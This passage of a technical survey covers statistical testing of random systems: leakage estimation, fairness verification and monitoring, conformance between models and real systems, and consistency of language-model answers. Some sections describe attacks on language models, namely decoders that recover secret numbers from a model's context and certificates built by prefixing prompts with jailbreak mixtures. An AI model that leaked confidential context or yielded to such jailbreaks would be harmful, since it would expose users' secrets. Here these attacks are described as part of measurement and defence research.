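Response times and network traffic can take so many values that few outputs repeat, which makes a table of counts useless. Because similar outputs may still come from the same secret, *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) trains a classifier to predict the secret from the output. The classifier's error rate on runs held back from training estimates the Bayes risk, which is 1 minus the Bayes vulnerability. The tool compares a table of counts with nearest-neighbour rules, which predict the secret that produced the closest outputs in the training data, and selects the method that converges fastest.

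| System | Counts | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 secrets, 10,000 outputs, little noise | 35,016 runs | 333 runs |
| 100 secrets, 100 outputs, random channel | 10,070 runs | 10,070 runs |
| 2 secrets, 10,000 outputs, secret = parity of output | 22,908 runs | 29,863 runs |

The first and last rows give the number of runs each method needed to meet a 5 per cent convergence criterion, and the middle row uses a stricter criterion of 0.5 per cent. The random channel leaks so little that five runs are enough to meet the 5 per cent criterion. In the last system, every output has neighbours that belong to the other secret, so closeness misleads the classifier.

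Cherubin and colleagues also tried the tool on the locations of users in San Francisco, with 400 possible cells as secrets and added noise to protect them. They compared it with leakiEst, an earlier tool by Chothia, Kawamoto and Novakovic that uses counts for discrete outputs. These are the estimates of min-entropy leakage in bits, from 100,000 examples and a grid of 115,600 possible outputs:

| Noise | leakiEst | F-BLEAU | True value |
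|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2.585 | 1.862 | 1.988 |
| Medium | 2.859 | 2.591 | 2.638 |
| Low | 3.105 | 2.983 | 2.996 |

The counts overstate the leak because the same runs are used to choose the best guess for each output and to score it. leakiEst did warn that the sample was too small. F-BLEAU scores its guesses on new runs, so its estimates are too low when the classifier hasn't learned the best guesses. With continuous noise, it estimated 1.802 bits when the true value was 1.987.

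As the number of runs grows, F-BLEAU's estimates converge to the true Bayes risk, though for continuous outputs this requires mild conditions on the noise. No theorem bounds the error after a given number of runs. The tool also gives no confidence intervals, which matters in small experiments. On about 1,000 timing measurements from European passports, F-BLEAU's classifiers were right 51 and 54 per cent of the time in two cases where chance was 50 per cent and leakiEst found no evidence of a leak. Even 1,000 independent guesses would have a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the 51 per cent is indistinguishable from chance and the 54 per cent is weak evidence of a leak, although Cherubin and colleagues treat both results as working attacks.

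### Why a failed attack proves little

No classifier can beat the best possible guess, so any classifier's success rate is a lower bound on the Bayes vulnerability. A tester can get a rigorous bound by fixing the classifier first and then scoring it on new runs. If it guesses 540 out of 1,000 secrets correctly, Hoeffding's inequality shows with 95 per cent confidence that its true success rate is at least 50.1 per cent. This works for any kind of output. A success rate of 50 per cent does not rule out a leak, because the classifier may be poor. The parity system reveals its secret completely, yet for some sample sizes a nearest-neighbour rule that takes a majority vote among several neighbours does worse than random guessing.

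Runs can't establish an upper bound on leakage without assumptions about the system. For example, suppose a system A outputs a random 64-bit number whatever the secret bit is. A system B uses a fixed random assignment of each 64-bit number to 0 or 1, and outputs a random number assigned to its secret. Anyone who knows the assignment can read the secret from a single output of B. But a tester who doesn't know it can't distinguish B from A unless an output repeats, because both produce a series of new random numbers. In a million runs, the chance of a repeat is less than 1 in 10 million. A procedure that certified A as safe would therefore certify nearly all such systems B too.

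If the number of possible outputs is known and small, outputs repeat often in a large enough sample, which makes an upper bound on leakage possible. With unbounded or continuous outputs, no sample is large enough to give an upper bound. For continuous outputs, the scored classifier still gives a lower bound, so Cherubin and colleagues' claim that no confidence interval is possible under such weak assumptions holds only for upper bounds.

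### Secrets in a language model's context

A language model's context is the text it takes as input, which may include confidential documents or instructions. Each possible secret in the context defines a distribution over replies. Long replies almost never repeat, so researchers usually measure the leak by how well someone can guess the secret from the replies.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) gives a model a secret number and asks it for something else, such as a list of numbers with the same number of digits. A decoder tries to recover the secret from the reply. The published results are the best over 18 prompt templates and several decoders. For two-digit secrets, the decoder recovered every secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If all 100 numbers are equally likely, perfect recovery means a min-entropy leakage of log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, the maximum. Prompts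 that asked for numbers caused most of the leakage, while open-ended and multi-turn prompts revealed almost nothing.

The paper also reports a "channel entropy" of 2.06 bits for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.54 bits for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where 6.64 bits means no leakage. These values can't be the uncertainty that remains after decoding, because perfect recovery leaves none. The recovery rates are easier to interpret.

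GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked a little when the secret had one or two digits and never exceeded chance when it had four or more. This shows only that these prompts and decoders failed. A stronger attack can recover more. For Claude Opus, an adaptive procedure nearly doubled the share of complete secrets recovered, to 82 per cent.

A leak can even push a guesser's score below chance. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), a model receives a secret word and writes a story without mentioning it, and a second model tries to identify the word. When the writer was told to actively hide the word, the guesser scored below chance for all but one of the models. The stories avoided the word's theme so thoroughly that they resembled it less than unrelated stories did. For example, a model hiding "patience" wrote about a furious day trader demolishing furniture. In a choice between two words, a guesser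 that is right 40 per cent of the time would be right 60 per cent of the time if it always switched its answer. A test for leakage should therefore look for scores above or below chance.

One can bound the leak from above by controlling how the text is generated. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) adds noise during generation so that a theorem limits the total leak. The experiments use GPT-2-small, a model with 124 million parameters, and a list of m equally likely secrets. The algorithm tracks the exact probability of each secret given everything released so far. The mutual information is log m minus the average entropy of these probabilities at the end of a session. This avoids the plug-in bias because the probabilities come from the model, not from counts. The entropy lies between 0 and log m, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the error in both directions. With 100 secrets,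 about 8,100 sessions are enough to estimate the leak to within 0.1 bits at 95 per cent confidence, however many different texts the model can produce.

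## How is the fairness of a random decision-maker tested?

A fairness test compares the probability of a favourable decision, such as a loan or a job offer, between groups or between two descriptions of the same applicant. A decision-maker can satisfy one of the several definitions of fairness while violating another. Testing the ratio of two acceptance rates can take many thousands of decisions. The result also depends on who applies, so a certificate of fairness for one population may not hold for another.

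### Three requirements

Let each run be one decision, let A and B be two groups, and let "yes" be the favourable outcome.

- Equal acceptance rates, or demographic parity: Pr(yes given B) / Pr(yes given A) ≥ 0.8. The number comes from the "80 per cent rule", a legal guideline on discrimination in hiring.
- Equal error rates: Pr(no given qualified and A) ≈ Pr(no given qualified and B), and likewise for "yes" among the unqualified. Equal opportunity is a weaker version that covers only the qualified.
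- Equal treatment of one person: for every application x, |Pr(yes from x with A) − Pr(yes from x with B)| ≤ τ.

To compare acceptance and error rates between two groups, the tester needs a random sample of applicants from each. Measuring error rates also requires knowing who was qualified, but a lender never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. To test equal treatment, the tester has to submit the same application twice with only the protected attribute changed, and past records can't provide such pairs.

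*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives an example of how a program can meet one of these requirements and fail another. The program offers a job to anyone from a top-five college or with more than five years' experience. It doesn't use the applicant's gender, so changing the gender never changes the decision. But in the assumed population, men average 15 years' experience and women 10, with a standard deviation of 5 for both. College ranks average 25 for both, with a standard deviation of 10. The program therefore accepts 97.8 per cent of men and 84.5 per cent of women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.86, which passes the 80 per cent rule but would fail a requirement of 0.9.

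A program can also accept both groups at the same rate while basing each decision on the applicant's group. For example, if it accepts group A applicants with even application numbers and group B applicants with odd ones, the acceptance rates are equal, but changing an applicant's group always reverses the decision. Acceptance rates can also differ when a program makes no errors. If half of group A and a quarter of group B are qualified, a program that accepts exactly the qualified applicants has an acceptance ratio (B's rate divided by A's) of 0.5.

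Bastani and colleagues also formalise a compromise, path-specific causal fairness. It lets gender affect the decision through a factor considered relevant, such as a college degree, but not directly. The test draws each woman's college attendance as if she were a man with the same other characteristics, then compares acceptance rates. The test also requires a model of how gender affects college attendance.

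### How many decisions settle a ratio?

Suppose the true acceptance rates are 0.40 for A and 0.34 for B. The ratio is 0.85 and the rule requires 0.8, which looks like a comfortable margin. But the ratio is at least 0.8 exactly when

Pr(yes given B) − 0.8 · Pr(yes given A) ≥ 0,

and the left side is only 0.34 − 0.32 = 0.02. With 1,000 decisions per group, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from about 0.75 to 0.95, so the question is still open.

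One decision from each group contributes a variance of 0.34 · 0.66 + 0.8² · 0.40 · 0.60 = 0.378. A one-sided test at the 5 per cent level that confirms the rule 95 per cent of the time therefore needs about

(1.645 + 1.645)² · 0.378 / 0.02² ≈ 10,200

decisions per group. If the groups differ in size, the smaller one sets the cost:

| Share of B among applicants | Decisions about B | Decisions in total |
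|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,200 | 20,500 |
| 10% | 6,500 | 65,300 |
| 1% | 6,100 | 611,000 |

Even with unlimited data on A, the test needs about 6,070 decisions about B. A tester who can choose the applicants avoids the long wait by drawing equally from both groups.

### FairSquare and VeriFair

Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and Drews (2016), in *Fairness as a Program Property*, treat fairness as a question of program verification relative to a population model, a small random program that generates applicants. Their tool FairSquare, described in *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017), looks for a proof instead of sampling decisions. It splits the ratio of two conditional probabilities into four joint probabilities, such as the probability that an applicant is qualified, belongs to the minority and gets a "yes". Each corresponds to a region in the space of applicants' features. FairSquare fills each region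 with boxes and adds up their probabilities under the population model to get a lower bound. It gets an upper bound by doing the same for the region's complement. The tool stops when the bounds are tight enough to decide whether the ratio meets the fairness requirement.

In the hiring example, a single box covers the rejected applicants, who have a college rank above 5 and at most five years' experience. Regions with slanted edges need many boxes, and even more when there are more features.

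VeriFair, the tool by Bastani and colleagues, only has to run the decision program. It draws applicants from each group, estimates the acceptance rates, and attaches to each estimate the error margin

ε = √((0.6 · ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + (5/9) · ln(24/δ)) / n),

where n is the number of samples and δ the failure probability. The first term grows very slowly with n and pays for checking after every sample. The tool then works out the margin for the ratio and stops when the whole interval is on one side of the threshold.

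For the rates 0.40 and 0.34, this rule would stop after about 60,000 decisions per group with a total failure probability of 0.05. That is about six times as many as the fixed-size test needs, partly because VeriFair bounds the two rates separately. Testing the difference above instead of the ratio would reduce this to about 54,000. A failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ would require only about 161,000 decisions per group.

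Bastani and colleagues compared the tools on FairSquare's own 39 benchmark programs, with a required ratio of 0.85 and a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ for VeriFair. In some population models the features are independent, while in others a Bayesian network links them. These are selected results:

| Decision program | Features | VeriFair samples | VeriFair | FairSquare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, 14 nodes | independent | 366,000 | 120 s | 4 s |
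| Tree, 14 nodes | linked | 524,000 | 190 s | over 900 s |
| Tree, 44 nodes | linked | 34,000 | 18 s | 353 s |
| Neural network, 2 hidden units | independent | 21,000 | 6 s | 436 s |
| Neural network, 2 hidden units | linked | 388,000 | 111 s | over 900 s |

VeriFair was faster on 30 programs, and FairSquare ran out of time on four. They gave the same answer whenever both finished. As the 14-node tree shows, FairSquare's running time depends on the structure of the program and the population model, while VeriFair's depends on the time per run and the distance to the threshold. Compiling the slowest case to native code cut VeriFair's time from 190 seconds to 0.58.

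Bastani and colleagues also ran VeriFair on a neural network that recognises drawings of dogs. Two other networks generated the drawings, one in the style of people from the United States and one in the style of people from elsewhere. The classifier and generator together have over 16 million parameters. The requirement was equal opportunity with a ratio of at least 0.85. The classifier fails it, since the true ratio is about 0.59, and VeriFair needed 28,000 samples and about ten minutes to reach a verdict at a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰. When the required ratio was lowered to 0.60, VeriFair took 84 hours, and at 0.59 it had not reached a verdict after 96 hours.

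### A different population

Both tools' results depend on the population model as well as the program. In the hiring example, if women averaged 8 years' experience instead of 10, the same program would accept 73 per cent of them. The ratio would fall to 0.75, violating the 80 per cent rule. A FairSquare proof does not protect against this because it applies only to the assumed applicants.

If the tester knows the make-up of the new population, they can reweight the old results. Each decision gets a weight equal to the applicant type's share in the new population divided by its share in the old one. In the example, women with at most five years' experience rise from 15.9 to 27.4 per cent of applicants, so decisions about them get a weight of 1.73 and the others get 0.86. The weighted acceptance rate is 73 per cent, which is the correct value.

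Uneven weights make the sample less informative. Here 10,000 old decisions give about as much information as 9,100 new ones, but if the old share had been 1 per cent, they would give only as much as about 1,200. The method can't reweight types that never occurred in the old population. It also assumes that the decision-maker still treats each type as it did before and that the types capture every relevant change.

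### Monitoring and betting

The other option is to test the system on real applicants as they arrive. Bastani and colleagues suggest running VeriFair this way when no population model is available, but acknowledge that an unfair system may operate for some time before the tool detects the unfairness.

Thomas Henzinger and several co-authors have developed runtime monitors for fairness in a series of papers that *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites. A runtime monitor updates its verdict as it reads the sequence of decisions. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) contrasts this with static methods, which verify all runs of a system in advance. The monitor assesses only the current run, with statistical error bounds, and doesn't need access to the system's inner workings. For acceptance rates, it needs little more than the number of applicants and acceptances in each group. *FairMon* (Baumeister,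 Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitoring tool for high-stakes decisions such as lending and hiring. It extends the tool's specification language, RTLola, with operators for conditional probabilities, so that users can state fairness requirements concisely.

A monitor that recomputes an ordinary 95 per cent interval after every decision errs too often, as do the repeated Clopper–Pearson checks for HyperPSTL. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) avoids this by using a hypothetical gambler who bets against the system being fair as the audit's results come in. The audit rejects fairness when her wealth crosses a threshold.

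The same idea can confirm the 80 per cent rule. The gambler now bets that the ratio is above 0.8. She starts with wealth 1, and after each pair of decisions, one from each group, multiplies it by

1 + λ · (X_B − 0.8 · X_A),

where X is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". With λ = 0.05, the factor is 1.05 if only the B applicant succeeds, 0.96 if only the A applicant does, 1.01 if both do, and 1 if neither does. If the true rates were 0.40 and 0.32, exactly at the limit, the average factor would be 1 for any λ that she chooses before seeing the pair. Her wealth is therefore an e-process and would ever reach 20 with probability at most 5 per cent. At the rates 0.40 and 0.34 her wealth grows, and it takes about 5,700 pairs on average to reach 20.

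A second gambler can bet that the ratio is below 0.8. If B's true rate is 0.20, a well-chosen bet reaches 20 after about 140 pairs on average, so severe unfairness shows up quickly. In practice nobody knows the best λ, and an algorithm has to learn it from earlier results. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) uses bets between −1/2 and 1/2 and cites a bound on the average waiting time that grows as

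(1/Δ²) · ln(1/(αΔ²)),

where Δ is the average size of the effect, here 0.02 or 0.12, and α is the permitted error.

A lender that receives 100 applications a week from group B would need more than a year to confirm the 0.85 ratio. If the applicant pool changes during that time, the result reflects a mixture of the old and new pools. Starting a new test each month tracks changes more closely but gives each test less data.

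### Certificates for language models

A tester can make paired inputs for a language model by changing a word in a prompt. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool called LLMCert-B that uses such pairs. The tool keeps a pair of prompts fixed, such as requests to complete a sentence about a male engineer and a female engineer, and puts the same random prefix before both. A bias detector then compares the two responses. After testing 50 prefixes, the tool computes a 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability that the detector finds no bias.

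The prefixes came from three distributions: random tokens, mixtures of known jailbreaks (texts designed to defeat a model's safety training), and one jailbreak with noise added to its internal representation. The prompts were 250 pairs about professions that differ in gender, from the dataset BOLD, and 48 pairs about stereotypes that differ in race, from DecodingTrust. The table gives average bounds for the BOLD prompts on models from 2023 and 2024:

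| Model | Unbiased without prefix | Random tokens | Jailbreak mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.22–0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.60–0.83 |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.80–0.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 0.93–1.00 | 0.92–1.00 |

An interval from 0.93 to 1 is the best possible result with 50 samples. The limits are averages over 250 separate certificates, of which about 12 could be wrong at 95 per cent confidence. Pooling the 12,500 samples would give a much more precise estimate of the average over all the prompts, with an error of at most about 0.012 by Hoeffding's inequality.

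The certificates also depend on the detector, which agreed with human judgement in 76 per cent of cases on BOLD. Refusals counted as unbiased, and they account for some of the good results of GPT-4, Claude and Llama.

*Compared to What?* (2026) points out that benchmarks of this kind implicitly treat any difference between two responses as an effect of the changed attribute. But a model's responses also vary at random. If a model praises the engineer in half of its stories regardless of the engineer's gender, two independent stories will still differ in this respect half the time. Submitting the same prompt twice gives a baseline for this variation. Some recent methods instead use the same random draws for both responses.

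*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a successor by the same group, introduces a programming language for such specifications. A short program in this language expresses the earlier bias test, now with 1,000 samples. If none of them contained a biased pair, the lower bound would be 0.996. The paper refers to the earlier work for results on bias, and its new experiments concern other properties.

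One of these experiments shows how much a certificate depends on the chosen inputs. The vision-language model Qwen2-VL received simulated images of a road and had to say whether a right turn was possible. The correct answer was always yes. With 200 images for each kind of weather, the 95 per cent interval for the probability of a correct answer was 0.78 to 0.88 at noon in clear weather and 0.03 to 0.10 in heavy rain.

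## How can a verified model be compared with the running system?

A proof that an engine model meets a requirement with probability 0.99 applies to the real engine only if the two behave alike. Mathematics alone can't show this because nobody has a complete description of the engine, but testers can compare runs of the model with runs of the engine. The requirement that they behave alike is called conformance. Conformance also matters when engineers replace a slow controller with a faster one, or when a provider claims to serve a particular language model.

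### Two systems in one

Conformance concerns two systems, while a hyperproperty relates runs of a single system. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, use a standard construction that puts the states of both Markov chains side by side in one larger chain, with no steps between the two halves. If the starting states have the labels "model" and "system", a HyperPCTL requirement on failures is

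∀s.∀s′. (model_s ∧ system_s′) ⇒ |P(◇fail_s) − P(◇fail_s′)| ≤ τ.

This has the form of noninterference, with the choice between model and system as the secret.

In some logics, every run starts from the same initial state. For these, *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2020) adds a new initial state whose first step leads to one of the two starting points. The paper treats this step as an input, so the tester chooses the starting point for each run. If a fair coin flip determined it instead, the formula would need conditional probabilities, because an implication inside P would halve the gap between the two probabilities, as it did for noninterference in HyperPCTL*.

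### Three strengths of conformance

Suppose that a model answers a request at step 1 or step 3, with probability 1/2 each, while the system always answers at step 2. Whether they conform depends on how much has to agree:

| What has to agree | Largest gap in the example |
|---|---|
| One formula: "an answer arrives within 3 steps" | 0 |
| A family of formulas: "an answer arrives within t steps", for every t | 1/2, at t = 1 and t = 2 |
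| All events in the first 3 steps | 1, for "the answer arrives at step 2" |

The last gap is the total variation distance between the traces, cut off after three steps. Without a time limit, this distance can be large even for systems that are almost the same. For example, if one coin lands heads with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.501, the distance is at most 0.01 over ten tosses. It approaches 1 as the number of tosses grows, because the share of heads then identifies the coin.

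A formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) can count the heads in the first n tosses of a coin, for any n. *Linear Distances between Markov Chains* (2016) shows that the largest difference between two chains' probabilities of satisfying the same LTL formula can't be estimated from observed runs. It can be estimated if the formulas are built only from "eventually always" and "always eventually" and the tester knows the smallest transition probability. *Comparing Labeled Markov Chains* (2025) proposes another distance between chains and relates it to total variation on finite prefixes. For any bounded property, a small enough distance guarantees that the two chains satisfy it with similar probability.

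### What carries over from the model

Suppose that the total variation distance over traces of k steps is at most 0.03, and that the model satisfies a k-step property with probability 0.99. The property is true on some set A of traces. No set of traces has probabilities that differ by more than the distance, so

P_system(A) ≥ P_model(A) − 0.03 ≥ 0.99 − 0.03 = 0.96.

Bian and Abate prove this for every bounded LTL formula, so a single distance covers all such properties, including ones nobody had thought of when the test was run.

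Guarantees for hyperproperties weaken more when transferred from the model to the system. If the model satisfies a property of two independent runs with probability 0.99, the system satisfies it with probability at least 0.99 − (1 − 0.97²), or about 0.93. If the output probabilities for two secrets differ by at most τ in the model, they differ by at most τ + 0.06 in the system, provided that the distance between model and system is at most 0.03 for each secret.

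The bound is of little use for rare failures. If the model fails once in a million runs, a distance of 0.03 between the model and the system still allows the system to fail in about 3 per cent of runs. Confirming a failure rate near one in a million would require a distance of about 0.000001, and testing the system directly would be simpler.

Showing that the distance is small is also hard. As with leakage, a classifier that tells the traces apart gives a lower bound on the distance, but a classifier's failure to do so proves little. By a theorem of Bian and Abate's, if the distance is 0.03 and a fair coin selects the system, even the best guesser identifies it from one trace only 51.5 per cent of the time. Treating each trace as a separate outcome rarely helps, since with ten labels and 20 steps there are 10²⁰ possible traces, too many for a closeness test.

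If the transition probabilities of both chains are available, the distance can be bounded from single steps. Two states are ε-bisimilar if they have the same labels and if, for any set of states that one of them may enter next, the other enters an ε-bisimilar state with at least the same probability minus ε. Bian and Abate prove that the distance after k steps is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k.

For ε = 0.001, this is 0.03 after 30 steps and 0.63 after 1,000. No smaller bound holds for all chains, but the bound can be much too high for a particular pair. Suppose each run of two chains shows a, then a, then b or c with equal probability. One chain chooses between b and c at its first step, and the other at its second. Their traces have the same distribution, so the distance is 0, but the smallest possible ε is 1/2, which gives a bound of 0.75.

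### Comparing whole distribution functions

Wang and colleagues test the second strength of conformance for families of formulas such as "the run reaches the target within time t". If T is the time at which a run first reaches the target, the formula is true exactly when T ≤ t, so its probability, as a function of t, is the distribution function of T. Testing infinitely many formulas then means comparing two distribution functions. This works for any family in which raising the parameter can only turn the formula from false to true, or only from true to false.

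The test draws n runs of one system and m of the other and computes λ, the largest gap between the two observed distribution functions. If λ is below the tolerance c, the verdict is that the systems conform. The claimed confidence in the verdict is

1 − 2·exp(−2(λ − c)² · nm/(n + m)),

and the algorithm draws more runs until this reaches the required level.

The case studies all use simulations. For a Toyota engine controller, T is the time until the air-fuel ratio enters its working range. For a lane-keeping system, it is the time until the car is close enough to the lane's centre. Here Wang and colleagues compare a conventional controller, which solves an optimisation problem at every step, with neural networks trained to imitate it. For a solar power plant, the parameter is a limit on voltage deviation instead of a time.

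| Comparison | Tolerance c | Observed gap | Verdict | Samples at 95% | Samples at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine, detailed and simplified models | 0.05–0.40 | 1.00 | differ | 8–19 | 16–39 |
| Solar plant, detailed and simplified models | 0.05–0.40 | 0.94–1.00 | differ | 8–19 | 18–39 |
| Lane keeping, 30 neurons per layer | 0.05–0.40 | 0.98–1.00 | differ | 8–19 | 16–43 |
| Lane keeping, 45 neurons per layer | 0.05 | 0.36–0.38 | differ | 73 | 130 |
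| | 0.25 | 0.37–0.42 | differ | 250 | 950 |
| | 0.40 | 0.36 | conform | 3,600 | 10,000 |

The last row needs the most samples because the gap is so close to the tolerance. Wang and colleagues conclude that a large enough network can replace the conventional controller. But a tolerance of 0.40 is so loose that one controller could have settled in 90 per cent of runs by a time when the other had settled in only 51 per cent. Larger networks didn't close the gap. With 200 runs each, the gap was 0.31 for networks with 45 and 60 neurons per layer and 0.35 for the network with 300.

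The confidence formula has several problems. It is an approximation for large samples, but the algorithm uses it with samples as small as eight. Even in the limit, it is exact only if the two distributions are equal, although the test is meant for distributions that may differ by up to c. The proof, like the one for HyperPSTL, also does not account for the repeated checks. The verdicts for the engine and the solar plant are still believable, because the samples hardly overlapped. If two distributions were equal, samples of even four runs from each would separate completely only 3 per cent of the time.

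A sound alternative is to fix the sample size and apply the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality to each system. About 5,500 runs of each system are enough to estimate the largest gap to within 0.04 at 95 per cent confidence. For a single value of t, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2,300 runs of each, so covering all values takes about 2.4 times as many runs.

### Comparing paired runs

In *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), Qin, Hashemi and colleagues point out that two systems can satisfy a formula equally often and still behave completely differently. They therefore give both systems the same input and measure the distance between the resulting runs, for example the largest difference at any time. The systems conform if this distance is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

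This is neither stronger nor weaker than a small total variation distance. If a model always shows 20 degrees and the system always shows 20.001, every pair of runs differs by only 0.001 degrees, but the total variation distance is 1. Conversely, if a system outputs a random number between 0 and 1, two independent runs are within 0.1 of each other only 19 per cent of the time, so the system doesn't conform to itself. A tester can avoid this problem in a simulator by using the same random numbers for both runs, but this is usually impossible with a physical system.

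Qin and colleagues find a suitable ε with conformal prediction, which uses a sample of past values to set a limit for the next one. They sort the distances between k pairs of runs in increasing order and take the one in position ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ as the limit. For 1,000 pairs and δ = 0.05, this is the 951st distance. The method makes no assumption about the distribution, but the 95 per cent probability that a new pair falls within the limit is an average over possible calibration samples as well as new pairs. With 50 calibration pairs and the same δ, there is a 28 per cent chance that the limit covers fewer than 95 per cent of future pairs. Qin and colleagues nevertheless infer conformance whenever the limit is at most ε. For 95 per cent confidence in that conclusion, a tester with 1,000 pairs can use the 962nd distance instead.

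Their transfer result weakens the requirement and lowers the probability of meeting it. Suppose the model meets a requirement with a margin of at least c with probability 1 − δ₁, and the distance between paired runs is at most ε with probability 1 − δ₂. If the margin changes by no more than that distance, the system has a margin of at least c − ε with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂.

In the case studies, ε is often too large for the guarantee to be useful. For a simple simulated car with two controllers, the first controller kept a margin of 0.30 in 95 per cent of runs, and the paired distance was at most 0.71 in 95 per cent of runs. The guaranteed margin for the second controller is therefore −0.41, which allows violations, although its actual margin was 0.11. In the driving simulator CARLA, the car had to stay within 2.25 of the centre of the lane, and ε was 1.88. The cars started up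 to 1 away from the centre, so the first controller's 95 per cent margin can't have been much above 1.30, and the second controller's guaranteed margin is again negative.

### Other inputs and other controllers

Like a fairness certificate, a conformance result for one distribution of inputs may not hold for another. Suppose a braking model is exact on dry roads but overstates the probability of stopping in time by 0.5 on wet ones. If 1 per cent of the test runs are on wet roads, the overall gap is 0.005. In a season with 40 per cent wet roads, it is 0.2. Testing wet and dry roads separately avoids this problem, because a limit on the gap that holds for every input also holds for any mixture of them. Wang and colleagues note in their work on HyperPSTL that the line between random parameters and inputs is mathematical, not physical. A modeller can therefore treat the weather as random and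 get a guarantee for one climate, or treat it as an input and cover every kind of weather.

For inputs that vary continuously, Qin and colleagues test a grid of inputs, take the largest limit, and add an allowance for the inputs in between. With the simple car, they used 25 groups of starting positions and 650 runs for each, which gave a limit of 0.76 and an allowance of 0.07. They claim that the sum of the limit and the allowance holds for all inputs at once with the stated probability, but they prove this only for one input at a time, and different inputs may exceed the limit on different random draws. Dividing δ = 0.05 among the 25 groups would make the guarantee hold for the whole grid at once, and 650 runs per group are just enough for this if the limit is the largest observed distance. The allowance is also uncertain, because it comes from a quantile of the observed rates of change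 rather than their maximum.

Some systems can detect when they are being tested. Wang and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the control software behaved differently in the laboratory and on the road. A model that conforms perfectly to the car in the laboratory would therefore predict the wrong emissions for ordinary driving. Detecting this difference requires comparing the same car under both conditions, with the condition taking the role of the secret.

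A new controller can cause the same failure without any intent. Suppose a model wrongly labels an icy bend as safe, and the old controller takes it in one run out of 1,000. The distance between model and system is then at most 0.001. A new controller designed with the model may take the bend every time because it is the shortest route, and the distance can rise to 1. Searching for the best controller in a model tends to find such errors, because a route that is safe only in the model can score better than one that is actually safe.

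A stronger requirement is that the gap stays within τ for every controller. Ábrahám and colleagues' version of HyperPCTL can quantify over schedulers, but a scheduler's choices can depend on which half of the combined chain it is in, just as they can depend on a secret. A scheduler could brake in one half and accelerate in the other, producing a gap even between identical systems. The formula therefore has to consider only schedulers that make the same choices after the same observations in both halves.

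Bian and Abate's step-by-step bound can also cover every such controller if ε holds for every action in every state. Checking this by sampling takes many trials. A system with 1,000 observable states, five actions and two possible results per action has 5,000 probabilities to estimate. Estimating all of them to within 0.001 at 95 per cent confidence takes about 6 million trials each by Hoeffding's inequality, or 30 billion in total.

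## Should a consistent language model give matching answers or matching distributions?

Suppose two people ask a language model the same medical question in different words, and the model draws each answer at random. We could require that the two answers usually match, or that each possible answer has the same probability for both people. The first requirement suits advice to a single user, and the second suits equal treatment and the protection of secrets. A model that answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time to both wordings meets the second requirement, but its two answers match only half the time.

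### Two formulas

Both requirements need an outcome label, which assigns each complete reply to one of k categories, such as "yes", "no" and "refused". Let run π answer the first prompt and run π′ the second, and let i_π mean that π has ended in category i. In the notation of HyperPCTL*, the requirements are:

- **Trace-pair agreement of at least c:** P^(π,π′)(◇(1_π ∧ 1_π′) ∨ … ∨ ◇(k_π ∧ k_π′)) ≥ c
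- **Distributional equality within τ:** |P^π(◇i_π) − P^π′(◇i_π′)| ≤ τ for every category i

The first depends on how one pairs the runs, and the second doesn't.

### Agreement implies similar distributions

Let pᵢ and qᵢ be the probabilities of category i for the two prompts. Two independent replies both fall in category i with probability pᵢqᵢ, so the agreement is Σ pᵢqᵢ. Neither factor exceeds 1, so pᵢqᵢ is at most the smaller of the two. The total variation distance (TV) is the sum of pᵢ − qᵢ over the categories where pᵢ is larger, which gives

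agreement = Σ pᵢqᵢ ≤ Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ) = 1 − TV.

An agreement of at least 1 − η therefore forces the total variation distance to be at most η, and no category's probabilities can differ by more than that. The converse is false, as these examples with two answers show:

| "Yes", prompt 1 | "Yes", prompt 2 | TV | Agreement, independent runs | Agreement, shared random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
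| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.870 | 0.948 | 0.078 | 0.832 | 0.922 |

In the first two rows, independent runs agree equally often, although the distributions are identical in one and far apart in the other. The third row shows that the bound can't be improved.

High agreement also requires the model to be almost deterministic. The sum Σ pᵢqᵢ is an average of the pᵢ with weights qᵢ, so it can't exceed the largest pᵢ. To reach an agreement of 0.95, the model must give one particular answer at least 95 per cent of the time.

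The model's agreement with itself on a single prompt, Σ pᵢ², sets a ceiling. Expanding Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)² gives

agreement = average of the two self-agreements − ½ Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)².

Agreement between two prompts therefore cannot exceed the average of their self-agreements, and it equals this average only if the distributions are equal. It can still exceed one of the two self-agreements. In the last row of the table, the self-agreements are 0.774 and 0.901, and the agreement between the prompts is 0.832. The average is 0.838, so a gap of 0.078 lowers agreement by only 0.006.

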